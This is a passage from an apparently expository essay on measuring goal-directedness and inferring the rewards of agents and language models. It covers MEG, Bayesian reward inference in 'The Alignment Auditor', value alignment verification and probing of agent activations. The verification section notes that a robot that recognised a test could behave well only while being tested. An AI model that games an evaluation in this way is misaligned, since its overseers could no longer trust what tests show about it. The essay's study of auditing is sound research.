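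A more charitable explanation is that Taxi's normal reward subtracts a point for every ordinary step, so a fully trained agent might really resemble a policy produced by a dense reward more than a half-trained one does. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the score depends on how the agent compares with a particular set of reference policies, and the comparison is reliable only if those policies have had training similar to the agent's. For a large system, training one reference policy could take as much computation as training the system itself, and the Taxi classifier needed a hundred of them.

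The idea of learning to interpret an agent's behaviour from a population of other agents is older. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict what agents in gridworlds would do next. One group of agents had randomly sampled rewards for four coloured objects and planned their routes to them. Given an agent's past behaviour, the network could predict which object it would go for. The network could also learn that some agents act on false beliefs. If an object moved while an agent couldn't see it, the network could predict that the agent would still head for the old location. This method predicts behaviour more directly than the coherence ratio does, and it doesn't require writing down a reward function. But its predictions depend on the agents in the training set, so the Taxi problem applies here too.

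### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that needs no population or prior, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG is the amount by which a candidate reward function improves the prediction.

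For each level of return that an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. In an MDP, these policies have a Boltzmann form with a rationality parameter β, although the action values also allow for randomness in the agent's later choices. With m actions available at each step, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/m))],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions and the average is over the behaviour that π produces. A random policy scores zero.

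In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese on its left or right. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The candidate reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is log 2, or about 0.69, because it predicts exactly this behaviour. The score is then

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such a mouse clearly isn't behaving at random with respect to cheese, but they note that it could be given a negative score instead.

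When the reward is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any reward function in a chosen class achieves, so it depends only on the function that best predicts the policy. The coherence ratio depends instead on how much of the prior's probability falls on reward functions that make the policy optimal. An agent with one strange but definite goal could therefore have a high MEG and a low coherence ratio.

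Taking the best function has its own problems. On the three-exit grid, an agent that goes right and then to B makes two three-way choices, so its score can be as high as 2 log 3, or about 2.2. Now suppose a robot has broken down and stays at S for ten steps. A function that rewards only S predicts this perfectly, and the score is 10 log 3, or about 11. Restricting rewards to the exits hardly helps. An agent that wants to avoid every exit would also stay at S or J, and this explanation gives the broken robot a score of at least 8.6. (The observer would have to know that the robot was still able to move, since a system with only one option scores zero.)

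MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4×10 grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards a cliff. As they made a policy more random, its MEG score fell towards zero, both for the true reward and for the best reward that a neural network could find. They then tested optimal policies on easier versions of the task, enlarging the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. More policies do well when a task is easier, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to succeed.

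The best reward's score stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower reward function predicted this better. With one goal square, however, the search found only 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8. A thorough search over a class containing the true reward would have found at least 37.8. In general, the algorithm gives only a lower bound when it uses a neural network to represent the reward.

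An observer also has to choose what the reward may depend on. If it can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness, so MacDermott and colleagues say there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. If the observer leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

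Both MEG and the basic coherence ratio compare the agent with a random one, which is an easy test to pass. A thermostat, a habit or a table of fixed responses is far from random, whether or not we would say it has a goal. MacDermott and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Orseau and colleagues that uses Bayesian IRL to estimate the probability that a system is an "agent" pursuing a goal instead of "just a device". That seems closer to what an observer wants to know, but the answer depends on the priors for both agents and devices.

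### Is there a fact of the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. Their main objection is that goals can be described at different levels of detail. If a mouse goes to the cheese, it might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, one ingredient of cheese, or to stop being hungry. All of these goals fit the same path, so an observer has to decide which to include before measuring anything.

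They also object to treating the agent as if it were alone. Suppose two mice are looking for the same cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To work out the second mouse's goal, the first has to model what the second believes about the first, and so on. Methods that allow for this quickly become impractical because the number of strategies to consider grows exponentially.

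Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. The examples above support this, since changing the prior or the permitted rewards can reverse the result. But the score can still be useful. Once an observer has made the modelling choices, the score is a definite number, and a good fit should predict behaviour that the observer hasn't used yet. Experiments can also help answer some questions of granularity. If someone replaces the cheddar with brie, the mouse's next move will help distinguish "wants cheddar" from "wants cheese". However, the observer can't test every description that fits.

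### Checking alignment without finding the goal

Someone about to rely on a robot may only need to know that its policy does well under their own reward function, even if they don't know the robot's goal. Daniel Brown and colleagues studied how to verify this in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021) and compared the solution to a driving test. They count a policy as aligned in an environment if its regret under the human's reward is below a chosen limit in every state.

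On the three-exit grid, suppose the human's reward function is (0.5, 0.9, 0.2), so the best policy is to go right and enter B. A tester can check whether the robot follows this policy by looking at two actions, one at S and one at J. If the tester can read the robot's reward function and knows that the robot plans perfectly, it is enough to check that the function lies anywhere inside exit B's cone.

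A robot with the reward function (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) passes. If someone then closes B, the robot goes to C, which is worth 0.18 to the human, instead of A, which is worth 0.50, so it is aligned only in the first environment. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. For exact verification, they assume a rational agent. They also consider people who can't state their reward function, and test approximate methods in gridworlds and a driving simulation.

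This kind of test needs to establish much less than a full diagnosis does, so it can often give a firmer answer. It still assumes that the robot behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A robot that recognised the test and had a reason to pass it could behave well only while being tested.

### Inferring a language model's reward

Researchers usually treat a language model's prompt as the state and its whole response as a single action, so the problem has only one step and needs no planning. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a posterior over reward functions. They write that earlier attempts typically inferred a single reward function, which can make an auditor too confident.

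They began with small language models and trained a copy of each to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The auditor doesn't see this reward. For each prompt, it sees one response from the original model and one from the trained copy, and assumes that the trained model's objective favours its own response. The reward for a response o is

R(o) = θ·φ(o),

where φ(o) is a list of numbers from a language model that represents the text and θ is an unknown list of weights. The weights start with a Gaussian prior, and the likelihood is the Boltzmann formula for preferences described earlier. Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with another Gaussian, in which the weights are independent.

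The inferred reward scored the trained model's response higher in 75 per cent of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77 per cent for the larger Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using the larger model made more difference when the auditor judged single texts, raising the probability of ranking a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one from 0.83 to 0.92. On a second task, with helpfulness as the hidden reward, accuracy was about 73 per cent for both models.

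Predicting the choices is the important part of this test, because an unrestricted reward on responses could fit any language model perfectly. Here the reward must be a linear function of fixed features, which may be too restrictive for complicated objectives. Bou and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with their use of small models and of classifiers in place of human judgement.

They also updated the posterior in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The logarithm of the posterior's overall spread (the determinant of its covariance matrix) was −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 after one. Bou and colleagues describe this as a dramatic reduction in ambiguity, but if there are 2,048 weights, the width of Llama-3.2-1B, the typical variance of a weight is only about 29 per cent smaller. Accuracy on pairs was no better, at 75.2 per cent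 compared with 76.0, although the ranking of single texts improved. As the earlier example of the locked exit showed, a narrower posterior isn't necessarily more accurate.

The variance of the inferred reward is meant to warn the auditor about unfamiliar text. Its correlation with a text's distance from the training data was 0.989, but this follows largely from the form of the model. With independent weights, the variance is the sum of each squared feature times the variance of its weight. The features are scaled to average zero on the training data, so the variance must grow with a text's distance from the centre of that data, whatever the true reward is.

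Inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts gave a more useful result. A toxicity classifier identified the affected responses little better than chance, scoring 0.55 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The inferred reward's mean scored 0.63 to 0.70, and its variance scored 0.86 to 0.88. An auditor could therefore use the variance to find responses for which the inferred reward is less trustworthy, even if the variance can't confirm that the reward is correct for other responses.

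Finally, Bou and colleagues used the inferred reward to train the original model. With the posterior from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With later posteriors it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. This is good evidence that the inferred reward works as a training signal on this task. Bou and colleagues also take it as strong evidence that the method recovers the model's true objective, but many other reward functions might have worked as well. The method also learns from the contrast between two versions of a model, so it can only reveal what the extra training changed, and any goal that both versions share would leave little trace in the pairs.

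### Looking inside the agent

A reward function can predict behaviour well even if nothing in the agent corresponds to it. Someone could copy the optimal policy for exit B into a table of two instructions, "at S, go right" and "at J, enter B". The table would get the same coherence ratio and MEG as an agent that compares the exits and plans a route. To tell the two apart, we would have to test them in other environments or examine their internal workings.

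Xu and Rivera looked at internal activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. They fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. The training signal came from every token (a word or part of a word) in some versions, and from one or ten randomly chosen tokens per text in others. A classifier trained on activations from one set of problems could recognise the type of training from activations on another set, and it placed the ten-token models between the other two types. This shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace. It is only weak evidence that activations can reveal a model's goals, because all of these models were learning to predict the same kind of text.

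Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map of a gridworld, asked it to move to a goal square, and compared its moves with optimal ones on grids from 7×7 to 15×15. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

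Such mistakes are hard to interpret because the model might give less weight to distant goals, or it might just be bad at reading large maps. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues that could help, which is to measure the agent's abilities in separate tests and then compare its behaviour with the best that an agent with those abilities could achieve.

The model's most interesting mistakes involved keys it didn't need. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the experimenters removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67 per cent of runs, and it reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with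 76 per cent on matching grids without a key.

An observer who fitted a reward function to these paths would probably conclude that the model values keys, and this might be a good way to predict its next move. But the model may just have learned that puzzles tend to require keys. Putting the key far from the goal, or stating clearly that no door exists, would help to distinguish this belief from a desire for keys.

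Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look irrational on the real grid could be reasonable given the model's inaccurate map, as with the demonstrator who wrongly believed that exit C was locked. After the model reasoned in text about its next step, its activations contained less information about the layout and more about the immediate move.

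This is evidence that the model represents the task. No reward function fitted to its paths could provide such evidence. But the model may not use that information to choose its moves, since a probe can detect information that plays no part in the decision. A stronger test would be to change the goal's position in the model's internal representation, leave the map in the prompt unchanged, and see whether the model walks to the new position.
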